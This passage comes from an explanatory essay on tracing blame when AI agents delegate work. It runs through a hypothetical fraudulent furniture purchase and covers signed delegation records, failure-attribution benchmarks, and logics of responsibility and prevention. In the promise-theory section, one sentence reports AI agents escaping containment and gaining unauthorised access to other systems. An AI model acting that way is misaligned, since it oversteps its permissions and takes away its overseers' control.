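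In the purchase, O corresponds to Alice, P to Bob and the payment service to Carol. If O let P use O's access, the service would log P's payments as O's. Horton does not force O to introduce P properly, but F has a reason to make sure O does, because F would otherwise take the blame for G's agent.

Horton answers the criticism by showing that a capability system can record whom to hold responsible. But the record is meant for the party that keeps it. Miller and colleagues deliberately avoided non-repudiation (evidence that a party cannot later deny) and accepted that Bob could enter false data in his own log. The payment service could use a Horton log to decide whose access to cut off, but F would have to trust the service before accepting that log as proof.

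### Signing outputs and ancestry

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) presents a design for records that outsiders can check after an incident. The records should show which company's system released a given text and whether the previous company in the chain had authorised the delegation. The design assumes that the companies share no central authority or public log.

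To record an agent's outputs, the company that hosts it runs a separate program that computes a hash of everything the agent releases. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The program signs a record containing the hash, the agent instance, its parent and depth in the chain, an expiry time and a one-time number that helps to detect copies. The agent never has the signing key. If P's request named the fraudster's account, G could not later claim that its system had sent a different account number, unless it argued that someone had stolen its key or taken over the signing program. The signature, like the proof of P's authority, does not show how carefully P had checked the number.

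Liu and Yu compare three ways to record the ancestry of an agent:

- In a *signed linked list*, each new record contains a hash of the record before it, and the company that creates the new record signs it.
- In a *Merkle chain*, each record contains one hash computed from the whole ancestry. This makes it possible to prove that a particular ancestor belongs to the chain without presenting all the others, but again only the new company signs.
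- In a *co-signed graph*, both companies sign each delegation that passes between them. Their signatures cover a hash of the parent's record and the contents of the child's.

As long as all keys are secret, each design reveals when someone has removed or altered a record, or moved it to another chain. The designs differ once someone steals a company's key. The table applies the analysis to F as the parent and G as the child.

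| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| G's | Claim that F delegated a new task to G | Succeeds | Fails |
| F's | Change F's record after G's record refers to it | Fails | Fails |
| Either company's | Rewrite the end of a chain that lies within that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both | Invent a delegation from F to G | Succeeds | Succeeds |

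The first row matters most for attribution. In a linked list, a thief with G's key can compute the hash of one of F's records and sign a new record that refers to it. A Merkle chain has the same weakness, because the thief can recompute its hash too. Neither design requires F's agreement, so the record proves only that somebody with G's key named F as the parent. In the co-signed graph, the thief also needs F's signature. Liu and Yu prove that forging it would require breaking the signature scheme or the hash function.

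The extra signature requires F's system to be online whenever O delegates to an agent at G. If F's system refuses or does not answer in time, the delegation fails. Within a single company, a linked list is enough.

On a laptop, checking the ancestry of a chain of depth five took an average of 24 microseconds for the linked list, 73 for the Merkle chain and 499 for the co-signed graph. The verifier rejected all 27,000 invalid presentations that Liu and Yu generated. This tests whether the code enforces its rules, but does not cover attacks that the researchers did not think of.

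They also ran a small workflow in which one agent called another, which used a tool and a language model. Across 30 tasks per design, tasks averaged 771 milliseconds without records, 826 with a linked list and 813 with a co-signed graph. The co-signed graph should be slower than the linked list, so variation in the model's response time probably explains much of the difference. When the researchers submitted a false claim signed only with the child's key, the verifier accepted it in the linked list and rejected it in the co-signed graph.

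In a further test on three cloud servers, all 1,000 valid co-signed chains passed. Creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking one took 5.0, excluding encrypted connections and model response time. The researchers controlled every party in these tests, so the results do not show how often real companies would refuse to sign.

### Finding the agent that made the decisive error

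Signed records can show which company released each message, but somebody still has to work out which mistake caused the loss. Researchers working on *automated failure attribution* are trying to get language models to do this from the logs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of agents. Algorithms assembled the systems behind 126 of the logs, and each of these logs has at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error.

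A *decisive error* is a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several pairs meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues tested different ways of having GPT-4o read each log. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, in 53.5% of cases on average. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but even then it was right in only 14.2% of cases.

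Methods from 2026 do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failure and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then judges which of up to four candidate errors could have been corrected to prevent the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also starts from the final result. It selects the steps connected to that result by handovers between agents or by repeated details such as numbers, then gives a model these steps and a brief overview of the whole run.

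The table shows the percentage of Who&When logs in which each method found the right agent and the right step. Some methods also received the correct answer to the task the agents had failed.

| Method | Correct answer supplied? | Short logs: agent / step | Long logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | Yes | 54.3 / 12.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 |
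| One step at a time, GPT-4o | Yes | 35.2 / 25.5 | 34.5 / 7.0 |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | No | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 71.4 / 52.4 | 65.5 / 32.8 |

Stronger models also improve attribution without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several models directly on part of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs and the right step in 35.7%.

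Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. On the short logs, Qwen 7B found the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, while a classifier trained on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. They conclude that the models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. Some of the gain may come from the classifiers learning where annotators tend to place errors, since they were trained on labelled failures.

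Accuracy falls on longer logs. LongRCA, a benchmark from 2026, has 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. In a test where they did not supply the correct answers, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6% of the logs and came within five steps of it in 36.2%.

Attribution methods score much higher on artificial errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the words and character strings in each step. It found the right step in 90.9% of the failures in Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose makers inserted an error into each run, but in only 27.1% of those in TraceElephant, where the agents made their own mistakes. An inserted error may be easy to recognise without tracing its effects. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help to predict the labels. The results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how these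 methods would perform on F's logs.

### Why a complete log can leave the error disputed

Missing information explains part of the difficulty. Who&When records what agents wrote, but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant from 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system settings. Using full records instead of outputs alone raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the responsible step. If F had only the buying agents' payment requests, it could not tell whether O had told them about the total budget.

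Even with full records, which agent is at fault depends on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it. Under the rule in Who&When, the invention is the decisive error, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the error. If F had a budget-checking program that approved all three payments, the first rule would blame O for the overspending and the second would blame the program.

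Whether a mistake counts as decisive also depends on how the investigator corrects it. All three buying agents accepted the altered bank details. If an investigator corrects P's mistake and lets the run unfold from there, as Liao and colleagues do, the other two agents still pay the fraudster and F still loses $9,000. P's mistake is therefore not decisive, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". The whole loss then disappears, and the earliest of the three mistakes becomes decisive merely because it came first.

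Taken literally, their rule traces the fraud to an even earlier step, when O left out the words "in total" before any agent had looked at an account number. If an investigator corrects that omission and every later action, F loses nothing, so the omission counts as the cause of the fraud even though the fraud would have happened without it. Both definitions also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, but the buying agents may have worked in parallel.

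Experts disagree about real logs as well. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three specialists 289 complete logs and asked each to mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The specialists often had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that began by writing code.

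This figure is low partly because annotators could mark any number of steps. In TraceElephant, where annotators had to choose a single step, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72.

In et al. argue that language models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one answer when several are reasonable. They rank steps by the number of experts who marked them and score a model on how well it reproduces the ranking. All the models they tested did far better than chance. A ranking helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it is less useful to F, which has to persuade G that one mistake caused the loss.

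Rerunning a failed task with a suspected error corrected could provide stronger evidence than most methods, which ask a model to imagine what would have happened after the correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for such reruns. When Chen and colleagues let their system rerun failed tasks from suspected steps, its accuracy in finding the step responsible rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

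The gain is modest, and one successful rerun may be luck because an agent can act differently on the same input. To test whether a warning from O would have stopped P from paying, F and G would need many runs in a copy of the original environment, including the altered supplier record and the model version P used.

### Pseudonyms, shared keys and missing logs

A log can show which name was responsible for an action without showing who is behind that name. Miller and colleagues advise Carol to shift blame from Alice to Bob only if she believes Bob is not a pseudonym for Alice. Otherwise, Alice could misbehave as "Bob" and keep her own access after Carol blocks Bob.

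People can easily copy AI agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. Copies of the same model have the same hash, so accountability depends mainly on the link to the person. That link is only as reliable as the check of the person's identity.

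Shared keys obscure attribution in a similar way, because a service can't distinguish between agents that use the same key. Even in Liu and Yu's design, G signs for all its agents, so F has to rely on G to say which of them produced an output. This may not matter if F's claim is against G, but it does if G wants to find out which agent to repair.

Many companies could not reconstruct a chain even internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents. Logs are also fragmented. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool may keep its own log, and a call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision behind it. When a chain crosses company boundaries, no standard ensures that the companies'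 logs are consistent or even in compatible formats.

More logging would also expose more about people and businesses. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, but privacy often requires keeping those events unconnected. Otsuka and colleagues found no framework that achieves both. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing its contents. They still leave a record of when the agent asked for verification and from whom, and many such records can reveal how a company works.

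As a partial compromise, G could give F a signed hash of each of P's outputs and keep the text confidential unless a dispute arose. G would have to preserve the exact text, however, and the TraceElephant results suggest that F would also need P's inputs to find the decisive step.

### Identity and audit standards

Several standards cover parts of this problem. The table gives their status according to Otsuka et al. and Liu and Yu. The two Internet-Drafts may have changed since.

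| Standard | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which running program is at the other end of a connection | In production use, for example at the payments company Block |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | That the sender of a request holds the key tied to its token | Published by the IETF |
| Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials | Who controls an identifier, and what an issuer has attested about its holder | Recommendations of the World Wide Web Consortium |
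| A2A Agent Card | An agent's name, skills and login requirements, according to its publisher | Part of the A2A protocol |
| C2PA | Which tool produced or edited an image or other media file | In use, for example for images generated by OpenAI |
| AIMS | Which agent is acting and which person or organisation owns it | Individual Internet-Draft, with its security section unwritten in April 2026 |
| Architecture for auditing agent delegation | Which delegations and interactions took place between agents | Internet-Draft from May 2026 |

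DPoP would have helped the payment service reject a request from someone who had merely copied P's token. SPIFFE could have shown the service that the request came from a particular program on G's systems. Neither would have revealed that P was relying on a forged record. An Agent Card is weaker evidence because, even if the publisher signs it, no third party has to confirm its contents.

No single standard for audit logs had been widely adopted by April 2026. F and G would therefore have to agree in their contract on which inputs and outputs each company records, how long it keeps them and who may inspect them after a loss.

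## Does responsibility pass on with the task?

Even when complete records show who delegated what to whom, people may disagree about who was responsible for a loss, because it is unclear what happens to responsibility each time a task is delegated. Each new party might become fully responsible without making anyone else less so. Responsibility might instead be divided into shares. Or each party might be responsible only for what it accepted, because nobody can impose responsibility on anyone else.

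### Everyone in the chain is fully responsible

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, distinguish responsibility for a state of affairs from responsibility for an action. S(x, A) means that x is responsible for achieving the state A, such as F having new chairs. T(x, α) means that x is responsible for the action α, such as paying a supplier. Neither formula specifies who does the work, so T(O, pay) can be true whether O pays or gets P to pay.

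In this logic, nobody can be responsible for something that is not the case. The *success axiom* states this rule:

S(x, A) → A

"Responsible for" therefore means roughly "has successfully seen to it that". If F has no chairs, nobody is responsible for F's having chairs, even if someone promised to provide them.

Responsibility can also be nested. S(Alice, S(O, A)) means that Alice is responsible for O's being responsible for A. *Axiom Q* covers such cases:

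S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)

The axiom comes from *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* by Chellas (1992), who took it from the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* ("whoever acts through another acts himself"). Like "B for A" in the access-control calculus, it includes the earlier parties, but it concerns responsibility for a result rather than authority for a request.

Let L be the state in which P's payment has sent $4,500 of F's money to the fraudster. If responsibility for L is nested along the whole chain, the two axioms imply that everyone is responsible for it.

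| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S(Alice, S(O, S(P, L))) | Assumption |
| 2 | S(O, S(P, L)) | Step 1 and the success axiom |
| 3 | **S(P, L)** | Step 2 and the success axiom |
| 4 | **S(O, L)** | Step 2 and axiom Q |
| 5 | S(Alice, S(P, L)) | Step 1 and axiom Q |
| 6 | **S(Alice, L)** | Step 5 and axiom Q |

The logic has no degrees of responsibility, so Alice, O and P are each responsible for the whole $4,500. In a chain of fifty parties, all fifty would be fully responsible, so nobody could reduce their own responsibility by lengthening the chain.

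Axiom Q is hard to reject because it follows from the success axiom and two other rules that Norman and Reed accept. Under the first rule, which they call RE, if two statements are logically equivalent, whoever is responsible for one is responsible for the other. Under the second, whoever is responsible for "A and B" is responsible for each part. By the success axiom, "P is responsible for L" is equivalent to "P is responsible for L, and L is the case". So if O is responsible for the first statement, O is also responsible for the second by RE, and therefore for L by the other rule. Anyone who rejects Q must reject the success axiom or one of these two rules. Chellas derived Q in much the same way in his own earlier logic.

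The two rules are open to dispute because together they make people responsible for everything that logically follows from what they do. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap objects that someone who makes sure an injured man gets a bandage does not thereby see to it that anyone is injured. If P saw to it that a forged account received money, the rules seem to make P responsible for there being a forged account. Chellas replies that this misreads the sentence, which means that there is a forged account and that P saw to it that this account received money. On this reading, P is responsible only for the payment.

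### What delegating a purchase establishes

The derivation depends on its first line, that Alice is responsible for O's being responsible for P's being responsible for the loss. But Alice delegated a purchase, and the definition of delegation does not imply that someone responsible for a purchase is also responsible for a fraud.

Norman and Reed explain how an order creates nested responsibility. When Alice tells O to buy chairs, O acquires a commitment to her. O satisfies the order *whole-heartedly*, a term from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, if from then on it always has a strategy for carrying out the order and acts on it. Getting the right result by accident does not count. If O does satisfy the order whole-heartedly, a rule called RS gives S(Alice, T(O, buy)), meaning that Alice is responsible for O's being responsible for the buying. A version of Q for actions then gives T(Alice,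 buy), meaning that Alice is responsible for the buying. O's strategy may be to give P an order, and the same reasoning then applies to O and P.

This works well for a successful purchase. If P had bought the chairs within the budget, Alice, O and P would all have been responsible for buying them. But O broke Alice's order when it gave three agents $5,000 each, so rule RS does not apply to what it did.

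P did make a payment, and Norman and Reed think that whoever performs an action is normally responsible for performing it, with exceptions such as diminished responsibility. They chose not to extend this rule to the action's consequences, because those depend on how the world works, and they think it would be a mistake to write that into a logic. They separate what an agent *is* responsible for after an order from what it *can be held* responsible for after a failure. For example, investigators of an air crash need a model of how design, testing and maintenance contributed before they can hold the manufacturer responsible. F would likewise need an account of what caused its loss, which the delegation records do not provide.

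The logic is more useful for interpreting what Alice asked of O. Norman and Reed distinguish *forbearance*, which is responsibility for not doing something oneself, from *interdiction*, which is responsibility for ensuring that nobody does it. O paid nobody, so it complied if Alice's limit required only forbearance. Interdiction would have required O to make sure that no agent overspent her budget. "Up to $5,000 in total" is much more naturally read as an interdiction.

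But the logic cannot describe O's failure by saying "O is responsible for nobody overspending", because the agents did overspend and the success axiom makes that statement false. It represents O's broken duty only as a commitment to Alice, and it has no rule for deriving blame from a broken commitment. S and T therefore do not capture O's forward-looking duty before the payments, or the blame that might follow from breaking it.

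Alice could also have told O not to delegate. An agent can delegate by an order, a request or a hint, so the logic has no single action called "delegating" that she could forbid. Norman and Reed instead add a condition to the order, so that O must be responsible for the buying and must not be responsible for anyone else's being responsible for it. If another agent still ended up buying chairs for F, O would have kept to the order as long as O had not brought this about.

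Responsibility can also multiply among agents given the same order. If O gives an order to all three buying agents, then on the weak reading each is responsible for doing its own part. On the stronger reading, which Norman and Reed prefer, each is also responsible for the others' being responsible for theirs, which makes nine nested responsibilities for three agents. But if the order was to keep to a limit of $5,000 each, even the stronger reading would not have protected Alice's budget, because all three did so. O would have had to make them responsible for the total.

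For other orders, the number of agents matters. O could have required at least two of the three to confirm an account number before a payment. In Norman and Reed's logic, all three would then be responsible for making sure that at least two did so. If one agent crashed, the other two would both have to confirm the number. A threshold in Delegation Logic would block the payment until two agents had agreed, but would not make any of them responsible for getting the check done.

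### Responsibility for making a disaster possible

Alice gave O a budget, and the loss certainly depended on that. Norman and Reed discuss how much responsibility a person bears for making someone else's harmful act possible. In their example, a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family.

Let *Later(A)* mean that A holds at some point in a possible future. Their argument runs as follows:

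1. S(consultant, Later(patient at home)). The consultant is responsible for the possibility that the patient will be at home.
2. Later(patient at home) ↔ Later(S(patient, murder)). The patient can be at home if and only if he can become responsible for the murder.
3. S(consultant, Later(S(patient, murder))). The consultant is responsible for the possibility that the patient will be responsible for the murder.

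From the third line, the weak version of axiom Q gives S(consultant, Later(murder)), which makes the consultant responsible for the possibility of a murder. The strong version gives Later(S(consultant, murder)), so there is a possible future in which the consultant is responsible for the murder itself.

Norman and Reed think the weak conclusion fits a charge of professional negligence, which commonly involves responsibility for a possible disaster. Even then, the consultant is to blame only if, for example, he knew about the connection in line 2. The strong conclusion would support much more serious charges, and they argue that legal systems do not generally accept it. The weak axiom, applied to F, would make Alice responsible for exposing F's money to a risk. The strong axiom would let F hold anyone who hands out a budget responsible for any fraud that follows.

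The argument has a gap before the two versions diverge. Line 3 is supposed to follow from the first two lines by rule RE, which lets people swap equivalent statements. But RE applies only to logically equivalent statements, and line 2 is just a fact about this patient.

Without this restriction, anyone responsible for anything would be responsible for everything that is true. Suppose Alice is responsible for there being a plant in her office. By the success axiom, there is a plant in her office. Paris is in France, so both statements are true, and therefore "there is a plant in Alice's office if and only if Paris is in France" is also true. If RE applied to equivalences of this sort, Alice would be responsible for Paris being in France.

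The consultant may still be responsible for the danger, but that conclusion needs a premise about causes or what he could foresee. The same is true of Alice. If supplier fraud was rare and F's approved list had always been reliable, giving O a budget might have been reasonable.

### When the next agent has a choice

Belnap and his colleague Michael Perloff developed a logic in which the first line of the derivation can never be true. They analyse what it means for an agent to *see to it that* something is the case, which logicians shorten to *stit*. In their model, time branches into possible futures, and the options open to an agent at a given moment sort those futures into groups. An agent sees to it that A if two conditions hold:

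- At some earlier moment, its choice guaranteed A.
- At that moment, A could still have turned out false if the agent had chosen differently.

Belnap adds a condition he calls Something Happens. If several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible, so no agent's choice can remove an option that another agent has at that moment.

It follows that O cannot see to it that P sees to it that L. There are three cases:

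- **P chooses after O.** P still has an option that leaves open whether L happens, so O's choice did not guarantee L.
- **P chooses before O.** P has already guaranteed L, so O's choice makes no difference to whether P sees to it.
- **They choose at the same moment.** Every option of P's is compatible with O's choice. O's choice could guarantee that P sees to L only if L happened whatever P chose, but then P's choice would make no difference to L.

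Chellas shows that axiom Q is valid in Belnap and Perloff's logic, but only trivially, because its "if" part is always false when the two agents are different. Norman and Reed's claim that Belnap and Perloff cannot accept Q is therefore not strictly correct. Chellas finds it bizarre to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something, and suggests dropping Something Happens if it is the cause of that denial.

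For AI agents, the result is less strange than it seems. Suppose P were a simple script that always paid whatever account O named. P would have only one option, so in this logic it would see to nothing, and O could see to the payment by using P as a tool. But P runs on a language model and looked up the account on its own. It could have checked the number with the supplier or asked O about it. As long as P had such options, O's instruction did not guarantee the loss.

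However, the standard is too strict to be a general test of blame. A manager who tells a careless employee to handle dangerous chemicals does not guarantee an accident, since the employee might be careful that day, but most people would still blame the manager if one happened. The logic identifies who guaranteed an outcome, but people can also be at fault for making one more likely.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

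Instead of making everyone fully responsible, one can give each party a share according to how much control it kept. Let a *delegation degree* α between 0 and 1 measure how much of the power to decide passes on at a hop. At 0 the delegator decides everything, and at 1 the delegate acts with complete autonomy. In a chain of k hops, the agent at the end of hop j gets the weight

w_j = α₁α₂ … α_j (1 − α_{j+1}) for j < k

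and the last agent gets w_k = α₁α₂ … α_k. Each agent's weight is the control that reached it minus the control that it passed on.

Suppose P had handed the payment to a helper agent, H, and the degrees were 0.9 from Alice to O, 0.8 from O to P, and 0.5 from P to H.

| Party | Calculation | Share | Part of a $4,500 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 | $450 |
| O | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 | $810 |
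| P | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 | $1,620 |
| H | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 | $1,620 |

The agents' weights add up to 0.9, the first delegation degree, because whatever one agent passes on is counted in the weights of those after it. In this scheme, the remaining 0.1 of the responsibility belongs to Alice, the only human in the chain, because she kept that much of the control. An investigator who listed only the agents would leave that tenth unassigned.

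Equating the control that a party kept with the blame it deserves is harder to justify. If O had stopped supervising P altogether, the second degree would rise from 0.8 to 1. O's share would fall from 0.18 to zero, and those of P and H would rise to 0.45 each, so O would escape responsibility by neglecting its job. The opposite seems more reasonable, because a party that kept the power to intervene had a reason to use it, and one that recklessly gave up this power may be to blame for doing so. Theories that tie responsibility to the ability to prevent harm start from this power, but they also need to account for what the party did with it.

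The weights also don't depend on who made which mistake. O caused the overspending by leaving out the words "in total", but its share would be 0.18 even if it had passed on Alice's instructions perfectly. P's share would be the same whether it had checked the account number with three sources or none.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure the degrees. O gave P a spending limit, a list of suppliers and freedom to choose among them, but those terms don't determine whether the degree is 0.8 or 0.6. The results are sensitive to such guesses. If the degree from P to H were 0.9 instead of 0.5, P's share would drop from 0.36 to about 0.07, and H's would rise to about 0.65.

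Even with perfect measurements, there need not be a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people involved. Suppose two arsonists independently set fire to a warehouse, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The other's involvement doesn't make either arsonist only half responsible. If both fires were needed, there is a better case for saying that each arsonist merely contributed. But this is because each did less to bring about the result, and the same would be true of the first arsonist if lightning had started the second fire.

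Compensation is different, because the payments should add up to what the victim lost. F cannot recover a single $4,500 payment in full from each of three parties. If the parties agree in advance to use a formula whose shares add up to 1, it may therefore be a convenient way to divide the compensation, even if it doesn't measure how much anyone is to blame.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a more flexible scheme, a *responsibility tensor*. This is a three-dimensional table with a number from 0 to 1 for each combination of party, harmful event and kind of responsibility. Whoever sets up the system chooses the kinds of responsibility and records the weight of each. The table can separate kinds of responsibility that a single weight for each agent would combine. For example, F might choose "setting limits" and "checking payees". O could then score high on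 setting limits for the overspending, and P could score high on checking payees for the fraud.

The numbers are supposed to come from tracing the harm to particular components and then to the parties behind them. Where the provenance records are incomplete, the scheme only identifies the parties. F would then have a list of itself, G and perhaps M, but no evidence for any particular number.

### Responsible only for what one accepts

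In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) rejects the idea that one party can push responsibility onto another. He wrote in August 2026, after reports that AI agents had escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. His argument uses *promise theory*, which he and others developed to describe systems whose parts make their own decisions. In this theory, an agent is any independent actor, whether a person, an organisation or a program, and a promise is any announcement of what the agent intends to do.

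The basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. Burgess means this as a fact about control. O can promise Alice that it will choose buying agents and check their reports, but it cannot promise that P will pay the right account, because P decides which account to pay. At most, O can make a conditional promise to deliver the chairs if P does its part.

From this he derives the *Downstream Principle*, which holds that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it and for what they do next. A person who throws a ball does not determine whether someone catches it. Likewise, a customer who depends on a supplier can refuse a poor offer or arrange a backup supplier.

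In the purchase, this principle assigns a specific decision to each party:

- M's model accepted O's prompt and answered it.
- O accepted the answer and issued three grants. However bad a model's advice may be, the agent that acts on it is responsible for doing so.
- P accepted O's job, and then accepted the altered bank details.
- The payment service accepted P's request.
- F accepted the terms on which it used G's agents. If those terms put the risk of use on the customer, Burgess thinks that F took over responsibility for using them safely, except for serious bugs.

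This is closer to how an investigator would work than a formula based on control is. F and G could find each event on the list in their records and ask whether the party should have refused. Burgess expects that such inquiries will seldom find a single culprit. He also allows the balance of blame to shift if a party was negligent in what it offered or accepted.

But this theory requires very little for acceptance. Burgess says that a door handle promises to open a door by its shape and position. If that is a promise, P accepted the forged account number in roughly the sense that a lock accepts a copied key. A person who accepts a responsibility normally understands what it involves and could have declined. As Gabison and Xian point out, current language-model agents cannot genuinely agree to anything.

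The principle also tends to move responsibility towards whoever comes last. The payment service was downstream of P but knew less than P about where the account number came from. F, the victim, was downstream of G's service and could have arranged a second check on every supplier, so the principle counts against F too. The order of the parties does not determine how much checking reasonable care required of each.

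A more basic objection is that software cannot bear a sanction. P has no money to compensate F and no reputation of its own to lose. The payment service can revoke P's key to prevent further payments, but that would not recover the first one, and G could start an identical agent with a new key the same day. If responsibility ended with P because P accepted the job, F would have nobody to collect compensation from.

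Burgess does not really answer this objection. He suggests that society might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals, and he leaves each society to decide how to do justice. For now, he says, an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it. That would give F a company to pursue, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning that attempts to push responsibility upstream will end in frustration. He also gives the agent ultimate responsibility for protecting the user, and the user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. In F's case, the owner, agent and user are G, P and F, the parties already in dispute.

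The idea of acceptance is more useful when the accepting party is a company. Tomašev and colleagues propose a liability firebreak, in which one party accepts full liability and in effect insures the user against the failures of sub-agents. They call this liability *non-transitive*, meaning it stays with the party that accepted it, however many hops follow. If G had signed such a term, F could claim the $4,500 from G for each misdirected payment without proving which agent made the decisive mistake. If G had signed nothing, F would need a rule that makes G liable without its consent, such as vicarious liability, and promise theory does not justify such a rule.

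## Responsibility as the power to prevent

Much recent work in AI defines responsibility as the power to prevent a harm, which a company can have without having accepted any duty to use it. Under this definition, a party is responsible if, at some point in the events leading to the harm, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever everyone else did. Researchers call this *counterfactual responsibility*. Axiom Q passes responsibility back up a chain, whereas counterfactual responsibility is judged separately for each party, based on what that party could have done.

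Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. Each node is a situation in which one or more parties choose, and each end of the tree is an outcome. To find out where party *a* could have avoided a harm, one works backwards from the ends:

- *a* can avoid the harm from any harmless end.
- *a* can avoid the harm from an earlier situation if it has an action there that leads only to situations from which it can avoid the harm, whatever the others choose.

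If the outcome is harmful, *a* is responsible when *a* could have avoided the harm from at least one situation on the actual path.

The definition comes from the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated the principle in 1969 to attack it. In his best-known kind of example, Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, acknowledge Frankfurt's counterexamples but use the definition anyway.

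Software can easily create the same situation. Suppose G set up a backup program to make any payment that P declined. If P paid the fraudster and the backup never ran, P would not be responsible even for its own payment, because declining would not have saved the money.

The principle only makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but the definition also treats it as sufficient once the harm has happened.

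### Who could have kept the loss below $5,000

Let the harm be that F loses more than $5,000. The fraudster could have prevented this and is clearly responsible, so the tree can start after the fraudster has altered the bank details. The payment service pays whenever a grant is valid, so it makes no choice. Call the buying agents P₁, P₂ and P₃, in the order they pay. Each can either send $4,500 to the altered account or decline, and two payments are enough to cause the harm.

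| Party | F's loss when it chooses | Could it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $0 | Yes, by not delegating the purchase |
| O | $0 | Yes, by splitting the $5,000 among the agents |
| P₁ | $0 | No, because P₂ and P₃ could still both pay |
| P₂ | $4,500 | No, because P₃ could still pay |
| P₃ | $9,000 | No, because the harm had already happened |

Alice and O are therefore responsible, and the three agents that paid the fraudster are not. This is harsh on Alice, because anyone who delegates a task could have kept it, and under this definition she is responsible whether or not she had any reason to keep hers.

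Suppose F requires its buyers to use O for every purchase, and O's software gives each buying agent the full limit by default. Alice and O no longer have a choice. F loses the same $13,500, but nobody in the table is responsible for the loss of more than $5,000. This is a *responsibility gap*. But someone at F made the rule, and someone chose the default. Adding them to the tree would close the gap, so whether a gap exists depends on how far back an investigator starts.

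Responsibility also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. Each buying agent could have prevented the loss of its own $4,500, so each is responsible for that loss. If the harm is that F loses more than $10,000, all three agents are responsible, because all three payments are necessary and each agent could have prevented the harm by declining. When more than one party is responsible for the same harm, researchers call this *diffusion* of responsibility.

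### Choosing the order of decisions

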